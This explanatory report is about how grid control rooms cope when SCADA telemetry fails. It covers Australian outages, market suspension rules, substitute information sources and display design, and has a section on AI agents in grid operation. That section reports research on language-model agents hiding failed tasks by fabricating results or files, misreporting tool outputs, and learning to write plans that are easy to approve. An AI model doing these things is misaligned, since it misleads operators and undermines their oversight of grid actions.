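Several other companies then reacted to the engine's output by cutting their offers to the lowest permitted price. Prices at that time were settled on the average of six five-minute intervals, so a generator could still earn from the spike by producing more in the rest of the half-hour. The market price fell to −A$999.99 for the last three intervals, but the half-hour average was still A$2,387. An operator watching the generators would have seen output fall and then rise quickly, though neither change necessarily reflected a change in the line's physical condition.

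The Queensland case shows how operators can use targets and prices to infer what automation is doing. A sudden price spike in one region suggests that the engine has reached a limit, and the list of active limits shows which one. To judge whether the limit is real, the operator also has to know how old the line's rating is or ask the line's owner for the current value. This was harder for AEMO's operators because they had lost visibility of the market systems as well as SCADA, although plants kept receiving their targets.

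### When should AEMO have stopped trusting the engine?

AEMO can suspend the market when its systems fail, but the rules in force in January 2021 did not suit an engine that kept running on old data. All of the following had to apply:

- The engine had missed at least six intervals in a row, so that a large share of companies in a region received no instructions.
- AEMO did not expect the system to be available within another ten minutes.
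- Dispatch errors exceeded a threshold, such as 200 MW in New South Wales, 80 MW in South Australia, or 350 MW across two or more regions.

The dispatch engine missed no intervals, so AEMO could not suspend the market, however old the engine's inputs were. In some intervals, the differences between plants' targets and outputs did exceed the thresholds. AEMO attributes these differences to governors correctly moving plants away from their targets to support frequency. Comparing targets with outputs therefore could not distinguish a bad dispatch from local automation working correctly.

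AEMO acknowledged that the criteria had been hard to apply during a complete loss of SCADA, and published simpler ones in June 2021. Its current procedure, in *Market Suspension and Systems Failure* (2023), treats SCADA failures separately from failures of the dispatch process. Later outages did lead to suspensions. WattClarity's *Market Suspension*, a page on an Australian electricity-market news site, lists 55-minute suspensions after SCADA disruptions in New South Wales on 17 March 2023 and in Victoria on 22 April 2023.

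The automation keeps running when the market is suspended. According to AEMO's *Guide to Market Suspension in the NEM*, bidding and dispatch continue where practical, and instructions still go through AGC where possible. AEMO's staff can enter values by hand where the automatic substitutes are not good enough. If normal dispatch is impossible, AEMO can use the most recent valid advance schedule. It can also limit flows between regions and stop checking whether plants conform to their instructions. The public notice warns other companies about the problem, giving them reason to doubt an odd target or price. In the January outage, AEMO contacted plants and transmission companies directly but did not notify the whole market until 47 minutes after the complete failure.

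### Victoria, February 2021

On 24 January, AEMO could telephone companies whose screens worked. But on the morning of 16 February, AusNet, which runs Victoria's transmission network, lost its screens too.

One of AusNet's SCADA servers failed at 04:59 because of a fault in its solid-state drive. The others took over, so the operators noticed no effect. But the drives in all the servers had the same defect, which made them fail after a certain running time, and by 07:00 every server had stopped. At 07:03, AusNet and AEMO lost all SCADA data from the Victorian transmission system. AEMO again asked the large power plants in the state to leave AGC.

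AusNet's operators could still log in directly to the control screens of a limited number of substations and do some switching through a secondary system. They asked staff to go to the most important substations, watch for alarms and report back. AEMO monitored the flows between Victoria and its neighbours and saw no gross errors in dispatch. SCADA came back at 08:07, a little over an hour after it failed.

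During the same outage, Murraylink ran its flow back to zero, as designed. An operator who saw that flow disappear from a neighbour's reading could not have told whether the cause was the preset response, a fault on the link or an order from a person. Knowing the rule made the preset response the obvious explanation, and a call to the link's operator could have confirmed it.

The two outages suggest that how much operators can still find out depends on where in the chain the data stop. When only the central operator loses its data, the equipment owners can supply much of what is missing within minutes. When an owner loses its data, the central operator loses them too, and the remaining sources are a few substation screens, flows at the border, and people who have to travel to the site.

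### What operators ask on the telephone

People in the electricity industry ranked voice links first among the capabilities a control room needs to operate without SCADA. Research at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, helps explain why. Researchers there analysed transcripts of operators' calls from blackouts and found that operators call to learn what other people have done, as well as the condition of equipment. A meter can show that a line's flow has dropped, but a colleague can say that the plant behind it is reducing output, why it is doing so, and whether the reduction will continue.

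An operator who asks a plant only for its output learns how much it is generating, but not what its automation is doing. If the operator also asks whether the plant is on automatic generation control (AGC), what target it last received and what it will do next, the answers cover all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

Salmon and colleagues (2008), in *Representing situation awareness in collaborative systems*, studied people working together on the British electricity network. They argued that researchers should examine the awareness of the whole system of people and equipment rather than of one individual. On this view, nobody needs the complete picture as long as each person has the information their own task requires and can get more when they need it. This describes 24 January fairly well. Transmission companies had data on the flows, plants had data on their own outputs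 and control modes, and AEMO had the frequency data and the authority to coordinate them.

However, information in the system helps only if it reaches the person who needs it. Snowy Hydro reported that its signals were arriving late from 13:56 but that the control room did not ask for help until 15:17. Salmon and colleagues studied real work rather than simulated tasks, so their account is more relevant to control rooms, but they did not test what happens when telemetry fails.

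Adams and colleagues (2015) at Sandia National Laboratories interviewed operators of local distribution networks in Vermont for *Situation Awareness and Automation in the Electric Grid Control Room*. They found that good control-room work depended heavily on situation awareness, but concluded that the effect of growing automation on it was not well understood. These operators run local feeders, where they often have no plant or control room to call and depend on reports from customers and repair crews.

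Telephoning also takes time, however skilled the operators are. If one operator has to call 30 plants at two minutes each, the calls take an hour. The dispatch engine issues 12 sets of targets in that hour, so the first answers are out of date by the time the last plant replies. Several callers can divide the list, but then they have to combine their notes. On 24 January, AEMO took from 16:41 to 16:53 to ask all the plants to return to AGC, and some were back under automatic control while others were still following targets by hand.

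To check an automatic controller by telephone, the two sides also need to compare the controller's actual inputs, which TenneT's telephone check in 2019 did not cover. Whoever hears the answer has to be ready to believe it, and FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio were not.

### What frequency and border flows can show

Frequency is the fastest substitute for lost data and the hardest for a failed substation to corrupt, but it shows only the net effect of all plants, governors and customers. If one controller wrongly adds 200 MW and another wrongly removes 200 MW, frequency may hardly change while the lines between them overload.

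A frequency reading also covers only the alternating-current grid where someone takes it. Tasmania and the Australian mainland have separate frequencies because Basslink, the cable that joins them, carries direct current. On 1 March 2022, according to AEMO, the links between control centres that carried Tasmania's data failed, and at 12:04 AEMO became aware that it had lost all SCADA from the state. Basslink had been carrying 70 MW to Tasmania just before. A meter at the mainland end would have shown any change in that flow, but operators would have needed a frequency reading from Tasmania itself to tell whether the state's own plants were keeping up with demand.

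Operators can use border flows to locate a problem and to check calculated values. During the Victorian outage of April 2023, the state's calculated demand changed by 200 MW several times between 18:48 and 19:34, while the connections to other states operated normally, according to AEMO's *Victoria market suspension on 22 April 2023* (2024). If 200 MW of real demand had suddenly appeared, governors in the other mainland states would have supplied part of it and the flow into Victoria would have risen. An operator who sees calculated demand jump without a matching change in border flow should suspect the calculation first. The check is weaker for slow changes, because plants inside Victoria have time to adjust and the border flow can return to its old value.

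Tracing an effect to one controller is often difficult, even with full telemetry. On 14 October 2020, while Basslink was out of service, Tasmania's frequency swung more widely than expected, though it stayed within its normal range. AEMO's staff paused regulation in Tasmania for two five-minute intervals to see whether it was the cause. The swings continued, which suggested that AGC was not the cause. But AEMO later changed AGC's frequency bias, the setting *K* in the formula for area control error (ACE), and the swings became smaller. The pause may have been too short to reveal a contribution from AGC, or the new setting may have damped swings that AGC had not caused.

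This kind of test is informative in principle because the operator changes one controller and watches the result. Without telemetry it is risky, because the operator would be removing a source of control from a grid they can only partly see. They could judge the result only from frequency and border flows, which other controllers are changing at the same time.

### What a person at the substation can see

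A technician in a substation can read a transformer's tap position, see whether a breaker is open, and check which relay operated. The relay's stored event record may show the order in which devices acted. No remote substitute gives such direct evidence of what the automation did. The technician can also report what the equipment is doing now, including alarms that no longer reach the control room. AusNet sent people to its main stations for this reason.

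Sending technicians to substations is slow, and each person can cover only one station. If the drive takes 40 minutes, most of an average EMS outage has passed before the first report arrives. Companies therefore have to decide early in an outage, before they know how long it will last, and choose the stations where unseen automatic action would do most harm. A station with voltage regulators near their limits or a relay scheme that protects a heavily loaded line is a better choice than one whose flows a neighbour can see from the other end of the line.

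If operators can log in remotely to a station's own screen, nobody has to travel there. AusNet had remote login for only some stations. It also needs a working communication path, and a fibre break that stopped the SCADA data may also have cut that path.

The following table compares the main substitutes. The speeds are rough and assume that the source itself still works.

| Source | Speed | Coverage | What it reveals |
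|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a power plant | Minutes per plant | One plant | Output, AGC mode, last target and intentions |
| Call to a transmission company | Minutes | A region, if the company's SCADA works | Breaker positions, flows and voltages; sometimes the cause |
| Neighbours' data | Seconds | Border lines and the neighbour's own grid | Mostly effects |
| Local frequency | Seconds | The connected alternating-current grid | The combined effect of everything on the balance |
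| Dispatch targets and prices | Five minutes | Plants in the central market | What the engine ordered, but not what plants did |
| Remote login to a substation | Minutes | One station | Equipment positions and local alarms |
| Technician on site | Tens of minutes to hours | One station | Equipment positions, relay operations and local records |

Frequency and border flows give operators a quick view of a wide area, but they mainly show the effects of automation. To find out what a particular device did, operators mostly have to check one site at a time, by calling it or sending a technician. They can use frequency and border flows to decide whom to call, and the calls to decide where to send a technician. For example, a frequency that stays high suggests too much generation, and a rise in one region's exports suggests that the excess is there. A call to the region's largest plants may then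 show that one is still following an old automatic generation control (AGC) signal.

On 24 January, the transmission companies also told AEMO about events it had not asked about. At 16:45, ElectraNet, the transmission company in South Australia, reported that a bushfire had tripped several lines around the Cherry Gardens substation. AEMO's SCADA was just coming back, and its operators could see enough to respond. If this had happened half an hour earlier, they would have relied on ElectraNet to tell them what had tripped and what was still in service.

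### Losing the substitutes too

These sources help only after someone has realised that data are missing, and control rooms can't count on an alarm for that. AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) reviews 18 SCADA failures between January 2021 and November 2023. Five triggered no alarm, and control room staff found them by looking. AEMO had recommended alarms and heartbeat displays after the January 2021 outage and again after the New South Wales outage of March 2023. In the 2024 review, it went further and asked companies to use several overlapping checks, inside and outside the EMS, including one for values that have stopped updating.

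Notice of planned work is another simple source of information. In seven of the 18 cases, AEMO's control room, the network company's control room, or both did not know about planned work on the SCADA system. AEMO believes that operators could have restored service sooner if they had known. An operator who knows that a technician is changing a server at 14:00 has an immediate explanation for data that stop at 14:02, and a person to call. AEMO therefore planned a standard process for network companies to announce such work.

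In 16 of the 18 cases, AEMO lost data mainly because a backup or redundant system failed, though that failure was not always the original fault. Substitutes for telemetry can fail in the same way if they depend on the same equipment. A control room's telephone system, data link to its neighbour and remote access to substations may all run through one telecommunications company. A single network failure can then remove all of these sources, which look separate on an ordinary day, and leave the operators with frequency readings and whatever people can report by some other route.

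AEMO found that it and the network companies depended heavily on outside telecommunications providers, and that problems in external or internal networks had caused six of the 18 failures. It asked each company that supplies its SCADA data to consider a reliable, independent way to communicate with AEMO during a major network outage. It also planned to investigate alternative links from its control rooms to the networks of companies in New South Wales and Queensland. AEMO has a separate emergency messaging system for market notices in case the usual one fails.

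Two of the 18 outages lasted significantly longer because no SCADA specialist was available outside office hours. The operators on shift had to keep telephoning plants and companies until someone arrived who could repair the system. AEMO's review also listed the network companies' ability to analyse contingencies as a subject for later study. A company that can see its own lines but can't calculate how the next failure would affect them can answer only some of the questions AEMO's operators need to ask.

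## What changes when the automation is a learned model or a language-model agent?

Operators who lost telemetry in February 2021 could infer Murraylink's flow because engineers had set in advance how it would respond to a failure. A learned model has no such rule to look up, because its behaviour comes from training on past data or simulated practice. Its developers often can't predict what it will do in a particular situation. A language-model agent can also make its own plan, carry it out through other software, and write an account of what it did.

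How much this matters in a telemetry failure depends on whether the software only advises operators or also changes the grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the software may gather information and propose actions, but a person carries out every action. In joint decision-making, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing. Under full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of autonomous functions and takes over if they fail.

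### Tools that advise

GridOptions is the best-documented example in a working control room. It belongs to TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of the German one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for grid companies, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. It leaves the operator in full control.

GridOptions looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how substations connect them to one another. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110 kV grid and works from forecasts for the next day. It screens the possible arrangements with a fast, simplified power-flow calculation and keeps those that stay within limits for long stretches of the day. It then assigns a penalty to every switching action and every heavy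 flow, and finds the sequence of arrangements with the lowest total penalty for the day. Different weights on the penalties produce different plans, some with lower flows and some with less switching. A fairly simple plan often cuts the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

The tool is "AI" in a broad sense, because its first version searches and optimises but does not use a learned model. TenneT gives operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which the tool tests against each day's forecast and TenneT revises perhaps once a month. Calculating new plans every day was too slow, and it could have overloaded operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they apply it. A shortlist should also help when telemetry fails, because operators already know the few arrangements that a colleague is likely to have chosen.

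Koster (2025) observed two half-shifts in a TenneT control room for the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*. Koster described GridOptions as in early development. Operators compared the options it proposed with their own judgement and did the switching themselves. In one incident, the loading of a line or transformer rose to 110% and then 120%, although the forecast had shown no overload there. The operator devised two ways to reroute the power, tested both in the SCADA system's contingency studies and found neither good enough.

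GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software, so it would have had no basis for proposing a remedy for that overload. Live telemetry revealed the error in the forecast. If telemetry failed, operators would still have the day's plan, but they would find it much harder to tell when grid conditions no longer matched it.

Other transmission companies are also at an early stage. A benchmarking report by NESO, Britain's system operator, found that a handful were starting to use machine learning to search for better grid arrangements. NESO considered the interfaces of these tools underdeveloped for control rooms.

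Language-model agents are appearing first in grid studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), from the French grid operator RTE, describes software that lets an agent use 34 functions of a grid simulator, such as loading a network, disconnecting a line and running a contingency analysis. Picault and Goubet propose a workflow in which one agent drafts a plan, a person approves it, and other agents run the steps. In preliminary tests on standard test grids and grids of realistic size, an agent completed a multi-step contingency analysis. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how reliably it does so, and they list error recovery and checking results among the problems to solve before operational use.

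These agents change a model of the grid and cannot open a real breaker. But the design shows how much a result can be processed before an operator reads about it. A contingency analysis can produce more output than a language model can process at once, so the software filters or combines the results before passing them to the agent, which summarises what is left. The agent can request the details, but it must first detect that it needs them.

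In the United States, PNNL (2026) announced in July that it would work with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools for emergencies such as wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid. One aim is to reduce the burden on operators. Because language models can produce false answers, the partners will try systems that combine pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of physics. They will run the trials at PNNL's operations centre, which PNNL (2026) described in May as a simulated control room. The July announcement reports no results.

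Two sets of slides describe assistants for real control rooms. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from a US national laboratory, presents eGridGPT, a chatbot for operators. Amazon Web Services (2026) presents Co-Operator, an agent that draws on data from SCADA and AGC, runs simulations and recommends actions, with a "human in the lead". A telemetry failure would remove some of such an assistant's data when operators had most reason to consult it.

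### Systems that act without asking

Some AI already acts without an operator's approval, most clearly on the customers' side of the meter. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two kinds that have come into use in recent years. One continuously adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. The other moves consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until the evening. In RAND's model of a very cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Shifting consumption had little effect on prices but smoothed out sharp changes in demand.

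A control room sees this software only as part of total demand, so the software's actions can add to the confusion of a telemetry failure. In January 2021, an old line rating helped push up Queensland's price. Software that followed the price would have cut consumption, although the shortage may have existed only in the dispatch engine's data. The operators would also have had to explain the fall in demand.

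Suppliers also propose AI that would change the data. A sponsored article in the trade publication Utility Dive describes a hypothetical substation that reports zero current while neighbouring readings show power flowing. Software would flag the reading as wrong or even resolve the problem by itself. Such software could expose many frozen values. But if it replaces the reading with an estimate, the operator has to know, because an estimate that looks like a measurement can hide a telemetry failure.

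### What becomes harder to infer

A voltage regulator can move its transformer one step up or down, so an operator who knows its settings and last tap position can list the few positions it might be in now. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents, unlike traditional automation, can put together new sequences of actions, use other software and change tactics as they go. The equivalent list for an agent may therefore be too long to be useful.

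In principle, engineers could run a copy of a learned model to find out what it would have done. But they would have to give the copy the same inputs, and after a telemetry failure they may not know which readings reached the agent. A language model may also give different responses to the same input.

Learned models differ from older automation in degree. Nobody can reproduce the calculations of a learned model or a dispatch engine by hand, but an operator can look up which substitute AEMO's engine uses for each missing input. A learned model trained only on complete data may produce a normal-looking answer from incomplete readings, with no sign that anything was missing.

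Language-model agents can fill gaps in more misleading ways. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents that could not complete a task concealed the failure, for instance by giving unsupported results, substituting another source for an unavailable one, or fabricating files. They also describe "tool hallucination", in which an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist or misreports what a real one returned. They cite Yin and colleagues, who found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made this problem worse. These findings come from general-purpose agents. If they carry over to grid operation, an agent might report 180 MW on a line whose RTU had failed, without mentioning that the number was an hour old or estimated.

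Plans with several steps create a different problem. Suppose an agent tries to relieve an overloaded line with three commands, which rearrange a substation, lower plant A's output by 100 MW and raise plant B's by 100 MW. The link fails while the agent is sending them. If the commands arrive in order until the link fails, the grid can be in any of four states. If each command can get lost separately, there are eight possible states, or 2ⁿ for a plan of *n* steps.

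If only the command to plant A got through, the area is 100 MW short. AGC, if it is still working, raises output at other plants to make up the difference, and frequency returns to normal. The operator can't see from the frequency that the power is coming from the wrong places. The operator needs a copy of the plan to know which plants to call. Calling both plants reduces the eight possibilities to two, and the operator can then find out about the substation. The agent may also have resent a command or switched to another plan when no confirmation came back.

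A language-model agent might report that it lowered plant A by 100 MW and cleared an overload on a line. This report combines three claims that can be checked separately. A log can confirm that the agent sent the command, a meter at the plant can confirm that its output fell, and a reading from the line can confirm that the flow fell. The report itself is model-generated text and is no more reliable than the information the model had.

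Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish accounts written after the event, which may only rationalise the outcome, from useful explanations, which give evidence that someone can test. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and recommend comparing its summaries with the raw log of what it did. During a telemetry failure, this comparison can reveal that an agent reported a command it never sent. It can't show whether the plant carried out a command, so someone still has to call the plant.

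### Agents that had to warn before failing

One way to make an unpredictable agent safer is to have it call for help when it is about to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, turned this idea into an open competition with 100 participants. It was part of the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) series, in which programs control a simulated grid. Many of these programs use reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error against a score.

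The grid was about a third of a standard test network with 118 nodes. An agent had more than 70,000 discrete actions for disconnecting and reconnecting lines and rearranging substations, and it could also adjust generators' output continuously. A simulated opponent disconnected lines without warning. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically, which could start a cascade. The agent failed as soon as any customer lost supply.

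Agents could also raise an alarm for one of three regions of the grid. Marot and colleagues wanted to discourage constant alarms, so they modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm cost 1 unit. The budget recovered by 1.5 units per day and could not exceed 3, so an agent could raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait about 16 hours for the next. A useful alarm had to come between 60 and 10 minutes before the failure. Later than that, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and earlier than that, the warning would be too vague. For an alarm *m* minutes before the failure, the score was

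S = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where F was 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it named the wrong one.

| Outcome | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No failure | 100 |
| Failure, alarm 35 minutes before, right region | 100 |
| Failure, alarm 35 minutes before, wrong region | 67 |
| Failure, alarm 20 minutes before, right region | 40 |
| Failure without an alarm in the permitted period | −200 |

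The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest. The organisers calculated the total over 24 simulated weeks.

False alarms used up attention but did not lower the score. If an agent expects to fail with probability *p*, raising no alarm earns 100 − 300*p* on average, while a perfectly timed alarm for the right region earns 100 whether or not the failure comes. Even at a 10% risk, such an alarm raises the expected score by 30 points. The harder decision is whether to use the alarm now or keep it for a greater risk later in the week. A junior operator faces a fairly similar decision before waking a senior colleague.

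The leading entries relied partly on simple rules to raise alarms. None of the winners seems to have written a paper, but the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some details of their methods. One entry raised an alarm when the agent could not find a way to remove an overload. The second-place team combined rules with a neural network. The overload rule is easy for an operator to understand, but it may leave little time to respond. If the overloaded line disconnected 15 minutes after the alarm and the grid failed immediately, the alarm would have earned only 20 points.

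No human operator received these alarms, so the competition tested how well agents could time a warning, not how people would respond to it. The agents also received the complete state of the grid at every step, so although they had to recognise when they couldn't solve a problem, they never had to recognise that their data was missing or out of date. If a reading froze during a quiet hour, an agent that raises alarms only for overloads would not warn of a later overload hidden by that reading.

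### Checking an action and taking it back

Another approach is to check every action and undo those that don't help. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that divides this work between several language-model agents. Before applying a command to a simulated copy of the grid, one agent uses a power-flow program to check that the command is valid and will not make the simulation break down. A second agent then checks the whole network to see whether the original problem is gone and whether the action has caused a new one elsewhere. If the plan has not improved the network, the software returns the copy to its earlier state.

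*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a similar cycle in a program called GridDebugAgent. In one example, a user asks the agent to disconnect a line and report any problems. The agent runs a power flow, finds the voltage too high at two nodes, lowers the generators' settings and runs the power flow again, which shows no remaining violations.

Checks like these are valuable because a language model's first proposal may be wrong. In a simulation, however, the power-flow program can calculate the result of each action for the whole network, while an agent on a real grid would have to get it from telemetry.

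Suppose a line's reading freezes at 110% of its limit. The agent lowers the output of a nearby plant, and the true loading falls to 95%. When the agent checks whether this worked, the reading is still 110%, so it treats the plan as failed and reverses it, which overloads the line again. It may then try another plan with the same result. The checking procedure is working as designed, so the log would look like a record of careful testing in which failed plans were withdrawn. With the same procedure, the agent would have missed the overload if the reading had frozen at 95% before the overload began.

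Undoing an action is also harder outside a simulation. A program can restore a saved copy of a network exactly and at once, but a real power plant needs minutes to return to its earlier output. By then, demand has changed and a relay may have opened a line. Agents in the L2RPN competition faced a similar limit and typically could not act on the same equipment more than once in 15 minutes. *Grid-Agent* presents its checks and rollback as essential safety guarantees for using AI in a critical system, but the rollback can guarantee only that the simulated copy does not end up worse than it started.

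### When many companies use AI

A simulation by researchers at RAND includes something closer to a communication failure. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an earlier model in which some companies generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. At each step, the model cuts some companies off from the network at random, and a company that is cut off repeats its last action. One randomly selected company then has a chance to change its output or consumption, unless it is cut off. It chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

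exp(T × u(a))

where u(a) is the company's payoff and T determines how strongly it favours the best option. Bad choices are therefore rare but possible.

In the main experiment, companies with AI could consider every available action, while the others could consider only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each mix of companies. With one or three AI-equipped companies of each kind, the total benefit to all companies rose nearly to its maximum, about zero on the model's scale, and stayed there. With six or more of each kind, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs later fell to about −4.5 million and stayed there.

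The runs failed because of the size of the changes. When a company restricted to small changes made a bad choice, the next company could correct it. An AI-equipped company could choose from the whole range, and the others often could not make up for a bad choice. When the AI-equipped companies were also restricted to small changes, the system settled at about −970,000, far better than in the failed runs but worse than the roughly −15,000 it reached with only a few unrestricted AI-equipped companies.

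RAND's popular article about AI and the grid gives a different explanation, that operators without AI "struggled to make sense of" the others' unexpected moves. The working paper does not model whether anyone understands a move, so the simulation is evidence about how well companies can compensate for one another, not about surprise.

Tapia and colleagues are also cautious about their result, because they could not fully reproduce the original model's findings, tested only one decision algorithm, and did not model overloaded lines or cascading failures. In a separate test, they halved the risk that AI-equipped companies would be cut off, and the system did not collapse. Better communications therefore did no harm in the model. But the test is weak evidence about an agent that keeps acting on old data, because companies in the model stop changing their actions when they are cut off.

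The size of changes in output matters to an operator who has lost a plant's telemetry. If the plant was producing 300 MW and can change by at most 20 MW every five minutes, it must be producing between 240 and 360 MW 15 minutes later. If software can choose any output the plant can reach, the last reading stops being useful much sooner.

### Would an agent lighten the operator's work?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. The strongest counterargument is that operators already have too much to do, and an agent could take over the tedious work and generate explanations of its actions whenever they ask.

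The Australian outage of January 2021 shows how large that part can be. An agent could have kept a list of which plants had left AGC, with the time of each answer, and pointed out contradictions between the callers' notes. In Germany in 2019, staff took most of two days to compare the AGC inputs with the load-flow values for the same lines. An agent could have made that comparison every few seconds. A simple program could do this too, if an engineer had planned it beforehand. An agent might choose a useful comparison that nobody had planned, and the operator could ask it in ordinary language why frequency was low.

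Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, argues that people need automated tools and help sorting information because demand from data centres can change within tens of milliseconds. This is a good argument for automatic control but a weaker one for an assistant that waits for approval, because waiting for a person removes the speed advantage.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools and explanations are only part of the answer. People rarely study explanations in detail, and a wrong explanation can entrench a mistaken belief. They also reject the comparison with search engines, which people learned to use with reasonable caution. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. But trained operators who regularly practise without the tool may be less affected than the essay writers and programmers in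 the cited studies.

Whatever their long-term effect on skills, explanations on request may not help during a telemetry failure, because the operator must first have a reason to ask. FirstEnergy's operators, reassured by their empty alarm list, might not have asked an agent anything. If they had, the answer would have depended on where the agent got its data, and an agent that read the same alarm list would have confirmed their mistake.

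The counter-case is therefore strongest for an agent that has access to independent data and reports when a source is missing. Mitchell and colleagues describe testing the reporting by giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, and checking whether it reports the problem. Control-room staff could ask for the current reading from an RTU that technicians have disconnected for maintenance. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that they don't simply adopt it.

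An agent's mistakes during an outage could also affect its later behaviour. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want grid assistants to learn from operators' feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired person may approve a plan because it reads well, and that training on such approvals can teach an agent to produce plans that are easy to approve. An operator with frozen readings might approve a bad plan even after checking it carefully. If developers later train the agent on that approval, they will teach it that the plan was good, unless someone marks the period when the data were wrong.

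## What should a display show about automation it can no longer observe?

Twelve minutes after a substation stops sending data, a display may still show its voltage regulator at position +10. That reading was correct when the data stopped, but the regulator may have moved several times since. The display can't recover the true position, so at best it can show how old the reading is, estimate what the regulator has done since, and make the estimate look different from a measurement.

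Designers first need a way to detect that telemetry has failed. Software that treats a frozen reading as good will use it in calculations and show the automation's old mode as the current one.

### Showing that a reading is old

The most basic thing a display can show is the age of each value. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains a North American standard that requires companies to set criteria for judging the quality of their data and to show that quality to operators, for instance with colours or flags. The document's examples of suspect data include readings that have not updated within a set time and values that someone has entered manually in place of telemetry.

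The display should count a value's age from the moment it was measured, which works only if the RTU timestamps each value when it reads the meter and not when it sends the message. Counting from the last change can make a current value look out of date. Many RTUs report only changes, so a flow that last changed ten minutes ago may be current if the RTU answered a full scan five seconds ago. Counting from the last message is no safer, because an RTU with a hung program can keep sending an old value.

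Showing the age of information can confuse people even when the age is correct. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a software agent recommended route changes. Participants made better choices and accepted fewer recommendations uncritically when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the message also gave the age of the information, such as one hour, they did about as badly as people given no reason. The review suggests that the age was ambiguous. Participants could not tell whether fog reported an hour earlier had cleared.

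A grid display could avoid some of that ambiguity by showing how much a value could have changed since the last reading. If the display shows only "180 MW, 12 minutes old", the operator has to judge whether 12 minutes matters. If it adds that this flow can change by 60 MW in that time, the operator knows how far off the reading could be, at least on an ordinary day.

Alarms need a similar check, because an empty alarm list is reassuring only while the alarm program works. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm program fails, as one did in Ohio in 2003. The monitor can be a heartbeat inside the same control system, as long as a stall in the alarm program can't stop the monitor too. A display could also show the time of the last successful check above the alarm list, to help operators tell whether an empty list means that there are no alarms or that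 the program has failed.

### How European operators look for frozen readings

Frozen border readings caused the frequency deviation of January 2019, and the grid operators of continental Europe then collected ways to catch such readings. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes these methods. The basic requirement is that at least the first two measurements of each border flow come from different sources over different communication paths. The table lists the main automatic checks. The weaknesses in the last column follow from how the checks work and do not come from ENTSO-E.

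| Check | What sets off the alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged value | A border reading moves by less than a set amount for, say, one minute | A wrong reading that keeps moving |
| Two measurements of one flow | Their average difference exceeds a limit | Two inputs that secretly share a meter |
| Measurement against state estimator | The reading differs from the estimated value | An estimate that relies on the same frozen reading |
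| Sum of flows at a substation | The flows do not add up to zero | A whole substation that froze at once |
| Border totals | The first and second sets of readings give different totals | Errors that cancel in the total |
| Live reading against 15-minute average | The difference exceeds a limit | An average built from the same frozen feed |
| Scheduled exchanges | AGC and the scheduling system hold different values | Any error in a measurement |

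Companies still have to decide how sensitive to make each alarm. Suppose an operator has 40 border lines, and each healthy reading happens to stay flat for a minute about once a week. The unchanged-value alarm would then sound falsely about 2,080 times a year. If readings really freeze twice a year, 99.9% of the alarms are false, and staff will soon stop investigating them. Waiting ten minutes instead of one would probably remove most of the false alarms. It would also delay detection by nine minutes, which is short compared with the 44 hours that the 2019 fault lasted.

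Synchrophasors offer a more independent check. These devices measure the voltage wave at a substation many times a second and stamp each measurement with satellite time, so software can compare the phase angle of the wave at two distant places. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, mention them as a way to monitor the grid's dynamic behaviour. For a line in service, the angle also gives the approximate flow:

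P ≈ (V₁V₂ / X) × sin δ

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is the difference between their phase angles. On a 220 kV line with a reactance of 50 ohms, a flow of 180 MW corresponds to an angle difference of 10.7 degrees. If the difference shrinks to 5.3 degrees while the screen still shows 180 MW, the reading is wrong and the true flow is about 90 MW.

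If the line has tripped, the formula no longer applies. The angle usually widens because the power takes a longer route, so the formula would give a flow above 180 MW on a line that carries none. Even so, the sudden jump in angle is inconsistent with a flat reading. The check also depends on a separate communication path, because if the synchrophasor shares a fibre with the RTU, a fibre failure will cut off both.

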